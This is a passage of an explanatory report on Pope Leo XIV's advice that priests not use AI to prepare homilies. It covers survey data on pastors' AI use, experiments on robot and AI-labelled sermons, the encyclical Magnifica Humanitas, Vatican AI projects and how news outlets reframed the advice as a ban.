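Cameli and Sanders disagree less than they seem to, because they have different listeners in mind. Someone who wonders at midnight what Catholics believe about temptation may have nobody to ask, and an accurate answer would do them good even if no believer wrote it. The two positions do conflict over one feature of Magisterium AI, whose app description offers to "help draft homilies". Sanders's argument about access doesn't justify that feature, since people at Mass already have a priest in front of them. A better argument is that it saves the priest time, though Manalo adds the condition that he use that time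 for prayer and visiting the sick, or for listening to the people who will hear him on Sunday.

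## How many clergy use AI for sermons, and how listeners react

Leo had reportedly noticed clergy using AI to prepare homilies, but nobody seems to have counted how many Catholic priests do. Nearly all the available figures are for Protestant pastors in the United States, and they vary widely depending on who ran the survey and how.

### Surveys of Protestant pastors

Lifeway Research, the research arm of a Southern Baptist publisher, reported the lowest figures for AI use in *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *New Research* (2026), which the Christian polling firm Barna published with the church-technology company Gloo, found about twice as many users. ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026), the third in a yearly series, found hardly anyone who avoids AI.

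| | Lifeway Research | Barna | ChurchTechToday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,003 senior pastors | 442 pastors | 509 church leaders, 39% of them lead or senior pastors |
| Date | 2–24 September 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 |
| Method | Phone calls to a random sample of Protestant churches | Online, with quotas for church size, denomination and region | Not explained |
| Users | 42% | 87% | 78% at least weekly |
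| Non-users | 56% | 13% | 2.4% avoid it entirely |

Lifeway has the best method of the three because it used a random sample, which doesn't depend on who chooses to answer a survey about technology. It asked pastors to pick the description that best fitted their "own current use of AI or Artificial Intelligence for ministry". In response, 10% said they were regular users, 32% were experimenting, 18% were waiting to see better examples, 18% were intentionally avoiding AI and 20% were ignoring it.

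Barna does not publish the wording of its question, but it seems to have given pastors a list of tasks, which could explain much of the gap. A pastor who once had AI design a poster might tell Lifeway that he was waiting for better examples, and still tick "graphic design" for Barna. Scott McConnell, who directs Lifeway Research, points out in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) that some pastors may be using AI without knowing it, because many everyday programs include it. Pastors who answer online surveys are also probably more comfortable with technology than those who answer phone surveys.

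Half of the pastors Barna surveyed used AI for brainstorming, 37% for graphics, 36% for researching biblical or theological topics, and 34% for discussion questions or administrative work. Fewer (24%) used it to write or edit sermons, the use closest to Leo's concern. With 442 respondents, the margin of error would be about four percentage points even if the sample were random. A bigger problem is that "write or edit" covers both a pastor who reads out a chatbot's draft and one who had it shorten a clumsy paragraph. Leo's objections apply mainly to reading out a draft, and the survey doesn't show how many pastors do that.

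### Has AI sermon writing doubled?

Gloo's *Pastors Are Using AI More Than You Think* presents the same results under the heading "AI Sermon Writing Has Doubled". The Washington Times (2026) reported that 24% of pastors use AI in writing or editing sermons, "up from 12% in 2024". But the 12% is the share of pastors who told Barna in early 2024 that they were *comfortable* using AI to write sermons. Barna acknowledges that the earlier survey measured comfort and the later one measured practice, but still says in its summary that AI sermon writing has nearly doubled.

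A pastor may be comfortable with AI but never have tried it, or may use it and feel guilty. In the newer survey, 40% of pastors felt "conflicted" about AI. The newer figure also includes editing, which the older one apparently did not. So nobody knows how many pastors were writing sermons with AI in 2024, and the real increase since then could be much more or much less than double.

Comparing other figures from the same two surveys can be just as misleading. In 2024, 43% of pastors saw merit in using AI for sermon preparation and research, according to Michigan Public. In December 2025, 36% were using it to research biblical or theological topics. Comparing these figures as the headline does would suggest that AI research has declined, which is unlikely.

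ChurchTechToday's series is better suited to showing a trend because it reports the same measure each year, the share of preachers who have used AI to prepare sermons. That share was 43% in 2024 and 64% in both 2025 and 2026, which the organisers call a "stable adoption plateau". Their question evidently counts a single use, however long ago, so preachers could be using AI more often, or for more of their preparation, without the figure rising.

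The survey also probably overstates AI use among pastors in general. ChurchTechToday ran it with AI for Church Leaders, an online community of more than 8,100 members, and Exponential AI NEXT. Kenny Jahng founded the community, directs Exponential AI NEXT and edits ChurchTechToday, and all three groups encourage churches to use AI. Their followers are more likely than other pastors to use it, and the results support this. Only 2.4% of respondents were avoiding AI entirely, whereas 18% of Lifeway's random sample were avoiding it on purpose and another 20% were ignoring it.

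"Sermon preparation" is also a loose term. It can include running a finished sermon through Grammarly, which began as a program for correcting spelling and grammar. The Christian Post's *Majority of pastors now using AI to prepare sermons* named ChatGPT and Grammarly as the two most popular tools in its coverage of the 2025 results.

Together, the surveys suggest that a substantial minority of American Protestant pastors, and perhaps a majority, now use AI somewhere in their ministry. Fewer use it on the text of a sermon. The best available estimate is about a quarter, but it comes from one online survey.

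### What pastors worry about

Lifeway read pastors six possible concerns about AI and asked which they shared. Each concern was shared by more than half of the pastors. The most common was that AI content needs editing because it may contain errors (84%), followed by the difficulty of making sure AI uses reliable sources (81%). The least common was that "God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn't a person" (55%), which is the closest of the six to Leo's second reason. Baptists chose it more often than most (66%), and evangelical pastors chose it somewhat more often than pastors of mainline churches, the older and generally more liberal Protestant denominations (58% against 51%).

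Accuracy therefore worries more pastors than the argument about faith does. Their caution may fade as software improves, because better software can reduce errors, even though it can't turn AI into a person. Pastors were also responding to a list that Lifeway wrote, so 55% is the share who agreed with the argument when they heard it, not the share who would have thought of it themselves.

Valencia (2026), in *Pastors use AI but fear impact on spiritual guidance, study finds*, reports on another Barna survey, conducted with Pushpay, which sells software to churches. About 60% of church leaders used AI personally at least a few times a month, but only 33% said that their church used it. 49% worried about losing the authenticity of their preaching, and 70% thought AI could reduce their congregation's trust in them, though they could be wrong about that.

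### The missing figures on Catholic priests

No published survey from any country appears to show what share of Catholic priests use AI to prepare homilies. Martínez-Bordiú (2026), in *Preach from the heart, not with AI-generated homilies, priest says*, interviewed several priests and wrote that the practice seems to be starting to spread among some clergy, but gave no numbers. Parishioners' stories of homilies that sounded like AI can't be used to estimate the share either, because listeners rarely find out whether they guessed right.

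The National Study of Catholic Priests, a large American survey, would be the natural place to ask priests whether they use AI for homilies. It drew 3,516 responses in 2022 and surveyed the same priests again in 2025. *Morale, Leadership, and Pastoral Priorities* (Vaidyanathan, Cranney and colleagues, 2025), published four months before Leo spoke, presents highlights of the second round, which cover the subjects in its title. ACS Technologies, another company that sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans about AI and other topics in March 2026. That survey covered the views of churchgoers, and 21% of the responses came from Catholics.

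European research is similarly thin. A German survey in zur debatte (2024), the magazine of a Catholic academy in Bavaria, included church employees, but only 17.9% of them were clergy and the sample was not fully representative. *A Lack of Agency* (2025), an exploratory interview study with Protestant and Catholic leaders in Germany, found that AI has so far shown little potential for innovation in the church, according to its subtitle. Thomas Schlag, a theologian in Zurich, told the Swiss Protestant newspaper reformiert. (2026) that his team had interviewed 20 leading church figures, including pastors, and that the group was rather keen on AI. Interviews with 20 people chosen for their positions can help explain how clergy think about AI but can't establish how common its use is.

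The American Protestant figures are at best a rough guide to priests' use of AI, and they don't show whether priests use it more or less than pastors do. Lifeway found that pastors aged 65 and over were the least likely to be regular users (4%), and that pastors of churches with at least 250 people attending were among the most likely (15%). Catholic parishes in the United States tend to be much bigger than Protestant congregations, which suggests higher use among priests. But a Catholic homily is usually shorter than a Protestant sermon, so AI would save a priest less writing.

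### What churchgoers think

Researchers have some evidence on Leo's claim that people want to see the preacher's faith.

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. In the online survey, conducted from 2 to 7 September 2025, 44% agreed that they saw "nothing wrong with my pastor using Artificial Intelligence to help in sermon preparation", 43% disagreed and 13% weren't sure. The margin of error was 3.2 points. More respondents strongly disagreed (24%) than strongly agreed (16%).

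Men were much more accepting of it than women (53% agreed, against 37%), and people aged 30 to 49 were more accepting than those over 65 (54% against 38%). Support was slightly lower among people who attended at least four times a month than among those who came less often (42% against 48%), and it was lower among people with evangelical beliefs than among those without (40% against 49%).

McConnell commented that more than five in six churchgoers "have some pause" about letting pastors use AI freely. He counted everyone who didn't strongly agree that there was nothing wrong with it, including the 28% who somewhat agreed. The same method would show that three quarters of churchgoers don't strongly disagree. It is fairer to say that 44% agreed and 43% disagreed.

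The split doesn't show whether Leo is right. A churchgoer may badly want to see her pastor's faith and also think it harmless for him to ask a chatbot about the history of Corinth. Another may object to AI help because she thinks AI makes mistakes. Lifeway asked only about "help", so respondents had to decide whether that meant explaining a Greek word or writing a whole draft. The result does show that Protestant congregations are not united in opposing every use of AI by preachers.

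Another survey fits Leo's claim less well. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025. According to Christianity Daily, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor". Practising Christians were more likely to agree (34%) than non-Christians (27%), and about 40% of millennials agreed. The people who agreed don't seem to need to see a believer's faith before they take spiritual advice. But 72% of the practising Christians also worried about AI replacing pastors. Perhaps they think of advice as information, which any accurate source can give, and want something else from a pastor, which would be close to Louis Cameli's distinction between preaching and information.

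Pastors are warier of AI than practising Christians are. Barna found that 71% of pastors felt cautious about it, compared with 36% of practising Christians, and that 10% of pastors felt excited, compared with 32%.

### Robot preachers in Kyoto and Singapore

People's opinions about AI in general may not match how they react to a particular sermon. Jackson, Yam and colleagues examined listeners' responses in two studies in temples and one online, reported in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023).

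The researchers started from a theory about how religions spread. People more readily adopt a belief from someone who takes risks or makes sacrifices that would make little sense if the belief were false. The standard example is a person who says that a blue mushroom is safe and then eats it. Fasting and priestly celibacy work the same way, because few people would put up with them for a God they didn't believe in. A robot has no beliefs and makes no sacrifices, so the researchers expected it to be a poor preacher even if it said all the right things. This psychological theory is close to what Paul VI wrote about witnesses and teachers.

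The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, where a robot called Mindar has preached since 2019. Research assistants questioned 398 visitors as they left a sermon by either Mindar or a human priest. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could donate some of it to the temple. Of those who heard the priest, 80% donated, compared with 68% of those who heard the robot. Visitors also rated human preachers more credible than the robot, 3.51 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. The gap in giving was large among visitors who found human preachers especially credible, but almost disappeared among those who rated their credibility low.

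But the researchers had not randomly assigned visitors to a preacher. Only 39% of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the priest's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier giving, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The sermons also differed, and Mindar's came with special effects.

The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, avoided both problems. A robot preached on some days and a human on others, in random order, and both delivered the same text from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors could give away up to five Singapore dollars of their payment. Those who heard the robot gave roughly a quarter less, judging from the coefficient in the paper's statistical model. They were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple, and thought less of both the temple and the preacher. The researchers randomised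 days rather than people, over only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result more than the paper's statistics allow for.

Catholic parishes are unlikely to use robot preachers, and these results are weak evidence about a priest who reads a text that AI wrote. He is still celibate and still visits the sick, so by the researchers' theory he keeps most of what makes a preacher credible. The finding about the temple may apply better. If parishioners thought less of the parish after learning that a machine had written the homily, the harm would last beyond that Sunday.

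### The same sermon with a different label

The online experiment is closer to Leo's subject because it was about who wrote the sermon. Jackson and colleagues gave 274 Christians the same short text, telling some that a preacher had written it and others that a machine had generated it entirely. In fact, the lead researcher had written it himself, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

| Average rating out of 10 | "Preacher" label | "AI" label |
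|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the author | 7.55 | 4.40 |
| Likability of the author | 7.65 | 4.13 |
| Religious commitment after such a sermon | 6.41 | 5.41 |

Since the words were identical, the label alone caused these differences. This is the best experimental support for Leo's claim, because readers valued the text less when they thought no believer had written it. But the effect on commitment was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small to moderate, and much smaller than the effect on credibility. The commitment was also hypothetical, because people read the text on a screen and imagined how they would feel if they heard it in church. Some of the low credibility ratings follow almost by definition, since the scale asked whether the AI "believes the message", and most people think AI believes nothing.

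The AI label also left out the preacher altogether. To test the case Leo was talking about, researchers would need to tell listeners that their own priest had used AI for part of the homily and then delivered it himself. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this, or any new one on labelled sermons, in 2025 or 2026. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers rated a fictitious author, then learned that AI had generated or edited a stated percentage of the text, and rated the author again. The same design could show whether people object to any use of AI in homilies or only to use above some amount.

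Experiments with other kinds of writing give mixed results. PsyPost describes one in which people read a company's press release about a crisis. They rated the source's credibility at 4.40 out of 7 when they thought a person had written it and 4.11 when they thought AI had, a small but statistically significant difference. *The credibility of blogs written by generative AI*, a thesis with 220 participants, found no significant difference between human and AI authors of business blogs, whether the labels were true or false.

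*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) examines personal stories in local political debates. These are more like homilies than press releases or business blogs are, because readers expect the author to have lived through what the story describes. Readers found unedited accounts from community members the most authentic. They were most likely to suspect AI in stories that mixed lived detail with general themes. Some trusted those stories less once they learned that AI had written them, while others thought the points were still valid. Preachers use the same mix nearly every Sunday, so listeners may suspect them of using AI even when they have written every word themselves.

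In ChurchTechToday's survey, 46% of church leaders said they had not told their congregation about any use of AI, so many listeners have no chance to react to it. If an AI label lowers people's opinion of a sermon, a preacher has a reason not to disclose it, but he risks a worse reaction if they find out later.

### Persuading people and sharing faith

AI can move people even if it can't share faith. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which either an AI model or a human tried to persuade people in a typed conversation. The 6,923 participants weren't told which they were talking to. In most of the experiments the subject was British government policy, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

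Champion debaters, with weeks of notice and cash prizes, moved people by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, while AI moved them by about 13. Professional fundraisers also did worse than AI, both on policy and at fundraising. When participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21p and the fundraisers by 7p. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

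The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as much as true ones. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

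None of this contradicts Leo, because he did not mean persuasion when he spoke of sharing faith. The researchers assigned the AI its positions and could have had it argue the opposite. The debaters might have done the same, since they train to defend whichever side they draw. A speaker who would argue either side can still be persuasive, but he isn't showing his own faith, which is what Leo wanted from priests. An old priest who mumbles and changes nobody's mind could still give what Leo called a true homily, but someone indifferent to the resurrection could not, however brilliantly he argued for it. Most people at Mass already accept the beliefs in question.

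The study is evidence against a more practical version of the claim, that only a believer's words will reach people. Paul VI's remark about witnesses is partly a prediction about what works, so evidence about persuasion is relevant to it. If AI can move strangers to give to charity, it can probably write a homily that moves some of them to pray. Labeling the homily as AI-written might not prevent this, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

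It is unclear how far this applies to a parish. The participants had signed up for online surveys and exchanged typed messages for a median of about 14 minutes, whereas a congregation listens without replying. They had also never met the person or program they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom an audience already knows and trusts, and a priest may have earned his parishioners' trust over years of baptisms and funerals.

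## What else Leo has said about AI, and how the Vatican uses it

Leo's remark to the priests was an aside, but he had been talking about AI since the first week of his papacy. Much of what he has said concerns war, jobs, children and the power of technology companies. He has said less about thinking and speaking, but he had made a version of the muscle argument more than once before February 2026.

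### From his election to the end of 2025

Two days after his election on 8 May 2025, Leo told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on the condition of workers. He said the Church now had to respond to another industrial revolution and to AI, which raised new questions about human dignity, justice and work. He therefore saw AI as part of his job from the start, but he was thinking about its effect on society, not about how priests might use it.

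In June 2025, Leo sent a message to a conference in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance (*Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV, 2025). He worried about what AI might do to the "intellectual and neurological development" of children and young people. No generation had ever had such quick access to so much information, he wrote, but access to data "must not be confused with intelligence", which in his view includes being open to the ultimate questions of life. By this standard, a chatbot could give a priest every commentary on a Gospel passage without doing the main work of preparing a homily.

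Leo went further with the word "neurological" than in anything he told the priests, because it refers to the brain itself and not just to what a person can do with it. But he mentioned neurological effects only as a possible consequence, and he was writing about people whose brains are still developing.

On 21 November 2025, Leo spoke by video link to thousands of American teenagers at the National Catholic Youth Conference. *Pope Leo warns Gen Z and Gen Alpha* (Fore, 2025) reports that he told them "don't ask it to do your homework for you", because AI cannot offer real wisdom. He didn't tell them to avoid AI, but he wanted them to still be able to think, create things and make real friends "if it disappeared tomorrow".

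This is probably the most practical test Leo has offered. It resembles a study in which researchers let Turkish pupils practise with AI and then took it away for the exam. A priest could ask himself whether he could still preach on Sunday if chatbots stopped working on Saturday night. A priest who has preached for thirty years and uses AI once a month would pass easily, so the test is more lenient than Leo's advice in February.

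Homework is only partly comparable to a homily, though. A teacher sets an essay on the French Revolution so that the pupil will learn by writing it, not because anyone needs the essay, but a homily is meant for a congregation. If AI would give them a better homily, they need a reason to accept a worse one for the sake of the priest's development. Leo's argument about faith answers this objection better than his argument about exercise does.

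### Voices and faces

Leo came closest to his later advice in his message for the World Day of Communications, which the Vatican released on 24 January 2026 with the theme "Preserving human voices and faces". According to USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026), he accepted that AI can help with communication tasks but warned that "shirking the effort to think for ourselves" could in the long run erode people's "cognitive, emotional and communication skills".

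This is the same argument Leo made to the priests less than four weeks later, but without the comparison to muscles. It is broader, since it covers the emotional and communication skills a preacher needs as well as his intelligence.

Leo also wrote that people who surrender their minds and imaginations to machines are burying their talents. The image comes from a parable in Matthew's Gospel, in which a master entrusts money to his servants and punishes the one who buries his share instead of trading with it. The servant hands back the full amount, but he is at fault because he didn't use it. This argument differs from the one about mental muscles wasting away, because it would fault a priest who let AI write his homilies even if researchers showed that his skills were intact. The priest could reply that he was using his other talents, for instance by visiting the sick in the hours he saved.

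Leo wrote that to bury one's talents in this way is to hide one's face and silence one's voice. He feared that AI would turn people into passive consumers of "unthought thoughts" and of products "without authorship, without love". He was writing about the creative industries, but the phrases would also fit an AI-written homily. In February he said that such a text also lacks faith.

### *Magnifica Humanitas* on effort and education

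Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), is about how to safeguard the human person in the age of AI. He addressed it to all people of goodwill as well as to Catholics. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on 25 May.

None of the encyclical's 245 numbered paragraphs mentions homilies or preaching. Leo signed it less than three months after meeting Rome's priests, so he could have included his advice to them. The omission isn't surprising in a letter about society, work and war, and it doesn't suggest that he had changed his mind. But readers have to work out what the encyclical implies for homilies from passages on other subjects.

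The passages on education are the most useful. In paragraph 139, Leo XIV blames digital media for a culture of immediacy that leaves people tired, bored and indifferent to the effort of seeking the truth. In paragraph 140, he writes that every technology shapes the people who use it, so education about AI has to include learning when, and for which purposes, "it ought not to be used". He worries that quick answers and summaries will extinguish the desire to ask questions. Citing Plato, he says that people learn the deepest things slowly and in discussion with others, until understanding catches like a spark from flint. The Chicago priests he had praised in February were doing something like this when they met every month to discuss an article.

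Later in the same paragraph, Leo warns of a "subtle temptation" that makes human thought seem superfluous "precisely when it is most needed". He had also used the word "temptation" with the priests, and here he explains what is tempting about AI. His February advice, given three months earlier, reads like an application of this paragraph. He had decided that priests ought not to use AI to prepare homilies. He has not explained how to tell which other parts of their work they ought to do without it.

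Paragraph 146 could support a stricter reading of the advice. Leo fears an education in which a constant flow of information replaces "the essential exercise of research, reflection and discernment", and he asks for silence, reading and in-depth study. Because he lists research alongside reflection, it is harder to claim that he would object to AI only when it wrote the final text. But he is describing schools, where pupils do research partly to learn how, whereas a priest who looks up a verse in Deuteronomy usually just wants to know what it says.

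Priests who use AI can also find some support in the encyclical. In paragraph 152, Leo XIV calls it desirable for technology to relieve people of arduous or repetitive tasks, which could include preparing homilies for two funerals, a wedding and Sunday Mass in the same weekend. But in paragraph 150 he quotes a warning that current approaches to AI can "de-skill workers", and in paragraph 148 he praises Saint Benedict for uniting prayer and work. Preparing a homily is supposed to be both, so a priest who leaves the work to AI may also lose some of the prayer.

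### *Magnifica Humanitas* on words and witness

The encyclical also gives a fuller version of Leo's claim that AI can never share faith. In paragraph 99, echoing the Vatican's 2025 note on AI and human intelligence, he writes that AI systems have no body, don't know from within what love or responsibility means, and "do not understand what they produce". In paragraph 233, he adds that no computational system, however sophisticated, can create "a heart that gives itself".

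This certainty is in some tension with paragraph 98, where Leo admits that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated and that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work. If nobody knows much about what goes on inside, it is hard to be sure that the systems understand nothing. Leo would presumably answer that he is judging by a machine's lack of a body and a life of its own, which better software would not change, rather than by its internal workings. Functionalist philosophers dispute that understanding requires a body or a life of one's own.

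In paragraph 100, he lists three features of AI that call for care in personal use: it gives results easily, it seems objective, and it imitates human communication. He hadn't mentioned apparent objectivity to the priests, but it may be the feature most relevant to Pavanello's question, which was how to express the Gospel in the culture of a Roman parish. Leo writes that AI's answers reflect the cultural assumptions of the people who designed and trained it. Answers from a model that an American company trained largely on English text may contain assumptions about family, money or success that don't fit Ostia, and the priest may miss them because they sound neutral. This point would have answered Pavanello more directly than the comparison with muscles that Leo made in February.

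Leo writes that "when words are simulated, they do not build genuine relationships", only the appearance of them. He is thinking of chatbots that act as friends or advisers. A priest already has a real relationship with his parishioners, so the worry there is that simulated words would add nothing to it. Yet in paragraph 114 Leo gives reading stories to a child as an example of how people learn to care for one another. The parent usually didn't write the story, so Leo evidently thinks a person can show love with borrowed words, at least when the child knows they come from a book.

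He comes closest to discussing preaching in paragraph 238, where he calls the digital world "a new continent to be evangelized" and says it needs "generous missionaries who are mature in the faith". Only people can be such missionaries, but believers could still use Catholic chatbots as tools, such as those Longbeard sells.

### September and October 2026

Leo's later remarks on AI have been less about preaching. On the flight home from France on 28 September 2026, he told journalists that people should take experts' concerns about AI seriously, but that he was not in "panic mode", according to *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* (Peterson, 2026).

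On 30 October, Leo offered five considerations to a group of AI scientists at the Vatican. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists them, and two are at least loosely relevant. One is that "machines are tools, not persons", which restates a premise of his argument about faith. He objected to giving AI systems legal personhood because people harmed by them would then have to confront "a faceless entity". The same concern applies on a small scale in a parish, where someone hurt by a homily should be able to complain to the priest who gave it without being told that a chatbot wrote that part.

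The other is that "certain decisions must never be delegated". Leo was talking about decisions that affect life, freedom and the use of force, and his examples were placing someone on a target list or in a border-control database, so the statement probably doesn't cover homilies.

### The Vatican's own AI

The Vatican uses AI itself. Leo told the journalists on the plane that it had set up a commission on AI, and Peterson reports that the commission was originally meant to coordinate the use of AI within Vatican City and examine the risks and benefits. In November 2024, under Francis, the Vatican and Microsoft presented a digital model of St Peter's Basilica, built from about 400,000 photographs. AI helped to assemble the model and to find cracks and missing pieces of mosaic. Neither of Leo's reasons for advising priests against writing homilies with AI applies to this kind of inspection.

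In *Pope Implores Priests to Stop Writing Sermons Using ChatGPT*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) described an upcoming Vatican program that would translate liturgical texts into as many as 60 languages in real time. He wrote that the Vatican announced the program on the day Leo met the priests, and that the homily advice "sits awkwardly" with it. He also allowed that the program could be a logical step in the centuries-long effort to express biblical teaching in ordinary people's languages, which he associated with Martin Luther.

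The criticism that this is awkward has some merit. The Church already has approved translations of the fixed prayers and readings in many languages, so a live translation system would be most useful for the parts of a service that nobody has translated in advance, above all the homily. If the Vatican uses it for homilies, many pilgrims will receive AI-produced wording in the part of the Mass that Leo advised priests not to write with AI.

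The Vatican's use of AI translation doesn't conflict with Leo's advice, given his reasons for it, because the thinking and the faith are still the preacher's. The same is true when a priest has AI translate his own homily. A Korean pilgrim who might otherwise understand nothing can follow the translation while she watches the preacher express his faith.

The comparison does help clarify what Leo objects to. In a machine translation, AI chooses every word the pilgrim receives. If that is acceptable, the trouble with an AI-written homily must be that a machine supplied the thoughts, not simply that it chose the words. A priest might pray over the Gospel, write a page of rough notes with everything he wants to say, and ask AI to turn them into clear Italian. As long as the AI adds no ideas, this is closer to translation than to ghostwriting. Leo's advice, taken literally, rules it out, but his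 argument about faith gives him little reason to object, and his argument about exercise applies only to the practice the priest misses by not finding the words himself.

Other parts of Leo's teaching raise more questions about the translation program than the homily advice does. In January he asked for clear labels on AI-generated content, so the Vatican ought to tell pilgrims that the translation is by a machine, especially since they might take a mistranslated sentence for the pope's teaching. In paragraph 152 of the encyclical, he writes that protecting jobs must remain the general rule. The Vatican could hardly hire interpreters in 60 languages for every service, so the program would mostly provide translation that nobody provides now. But it would raise that concern about jobs if it replaced interpreters who already work there.

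In paragraph 10, Leo XIV criticizes uniformity, using the Tower of Babel, whose builders all spoke one language, as his example. He warns against the pretence that a single digital language "can translate everything, including the mystery of the person". A program that lets people follow the same Mass in 60 languages does nearly the opposite of imposing a single language.

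## How news reports turned the advice into a ban

Leo's aside to Rome's priests became world news in less than two weeks, and a few outlets described it as a prohibition. The Ukrainian news agency UNN ran the headline *Pope Forbids Priests from Using Artificial Intelligence for Sermon Preparation*. *The Sacred and the Silicon Valley*, an opinion piece on the European technology site The Next Web, called it the "Vatican's AI ban on homilies". Most reports were milder, but many still changed what Leo had said or whom he had said it to.

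### From Rome to Samoa

The remark first became public through priests who had been in the hall. L'Unione Sarda put "Don't use artificial intelligence to prepare homilies" in quotation marks in its headline, so its readers first encountered the advice as an order. Italian journalists are used to covering closed meetings through attendees' accounts. USCCB's *Pope encourages priests to reach out to those who are 'invisible'* (2024) reports that two Italian agencies relied on unnamed attendees when Francis spoke privately to about 160 of Rome's priests in June 2024.

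On Friday 20 February, Catholic World Report published Mancini's interview with one of the priests, and the Vatican released the dialogue. Cernuzio's report on the dialogue for Vatican News had a headline about friendship, envy and the internet. He mentioned AI at the end of his first paragraph, as an example of the pope's "specific recommendations", which fairly reflects its place in a long conversation.

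A day later, the American Catholic agency OSV News moved AI into the headline with Courtney Mares's story *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies* (2026). Mares took her quotations from Cernuzio's report and credited it. Catholic outlets including the National Catholic Reporter and Australia's CathNews reprinted her story over the next few days.

Secular outlets followed from about 24 February. The Journal's *Pope asks priests to use their brains not AI to prepare homilies* explained to Irish readers what a homily is, and called Leo's words "recommendations" and "advice". Sites that rarely cover popes then picked up the story. Wilkins wrote about the remark for Futurism, and by 26 February it had reached gaming sites, in PC Gamer's *Pope Leo's on the warpath about AI again* and Dexerto's *Pope Leo XIV warns priests against using AI to write sermons* (Busby, 2026). The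 celebrity magazine Hola! published *Pope Leo XIV tells priests to stop using AI for sermons* (Loreto, 2026) on 27 February. The Canadian broadcaster CP24 published *Pope Leo XIV tells priests to avoid AI for sermon writing* (2026) on 1 March, and the Samoa Observer published *Pope says priests should stop using AI to write sermons* (Vaa, 2026) on 2 March.

By then, outlets were rewriting one another's stories. On 27 February, The Express Tribune (2026) in Pakistan published a text almost identical to Busby's from the day before. The same day, *Pope Urges Priests to Resist Using AI for Sermons* (2026), on the Greek site thetimes.gr, closely followed Moeed's (2026) *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against Using AI to Write Sermons* and credited its picture of Leo to the same photographer.

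Most of these stories derive from Cernuzio's report. In the transcript, Leo says that intelligence "needs to be exercised", while Cernuzio's version has "must also be exercised". At least 13 separately written reports use Cernuzio's wording. Reporters could have read the transcript, but it came after a long speech about parish work, and Cernuzio had already picked out the most quotable lines.

### Counting the verbs

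A count of 28 English-language headlines about the remark from the weeks after the meeting gives a rough idea of how common "ban" was. It leaves out reprints, as well as articles such as Cernuzio's whose headlines did not mention AI. The Next Web's "ban" is included, although it appears in the line under the title.

| Main wording | Headlines | One outlet or writer that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Urges | 6 | thetimes.gr |
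| Warns | 6 | Busby |
| Tells | 4 | Mares |
| Implores or pleads | 3 | Wilkins |
| Asks | 2 | The Journal |
| Forbids | 1 | UNN |
| Ban | 1 | The Next Web |
| Something else | 5 | L'Unione Sarda |

Only two of the 28 headlines presented the remark as a prohibition. Readers could also take five others as orders: the four with "tells" and L'Unione Sarda's "Don't use". Seventeen used a verb of request or warning. The sample isn't random and covers only English, so the exact shares mean little, but "ban" was clearly not the usual description.

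None of the headline writers chose "invites" as their own verb. PC Gamer's headline contains "invited" only because it quotes Mancini's priest. One likely reason is that "Pope invites priests to resist AI" is awkward English and makes the advice sound like a social event. Another is that Cernuzio, whom most of them were following, had left out "I invite you to resist", so they had to supply a verb themselves. Mares wrote in her text that priests "should resist" the temptation, which is very close to the transcript.

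"Urges" is a little stronger than "invites", and "warns" implies a danger, which Leo did mention. "Implores" and "pleads" wrongly make a bishop talking to his own priests sound desperate, because people implore those they can't command. PC Gamer described him as "on the warpath" and "telling off priests" over a remark that people in the room heard as partly a joke.

Some of the articles were stricter than their headlines. At least five of the 28 used "demanded", "directive" or "instruction" in the text. UNN's short article has the pope forbidding in the headline, demanding in the first sentence and urging in the summary. *Pope urges priests to "resist the temptation" to preach using AI*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, also has him demanding in its first sentence. The rest of that sentence follows the opening of Wilkins's piece closely enough to look like a translation. Wilkins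 had joked that Leo "clobbered his priests with a distinctly 21st-century request", and if dev.ua was translating this, it kept the forceful tone but lost the joke.

IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against ChatGPT Sermons and TikTok Fame* called the remark a "directive" and an "instruction". It argued that Leo was "not speaking off the cuff", because he had chosen his name with AI in mind. But Leo introduced the remark with "Incidentally", which usually signals an off-the-cuff comment.

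### Rome's priests become all priests

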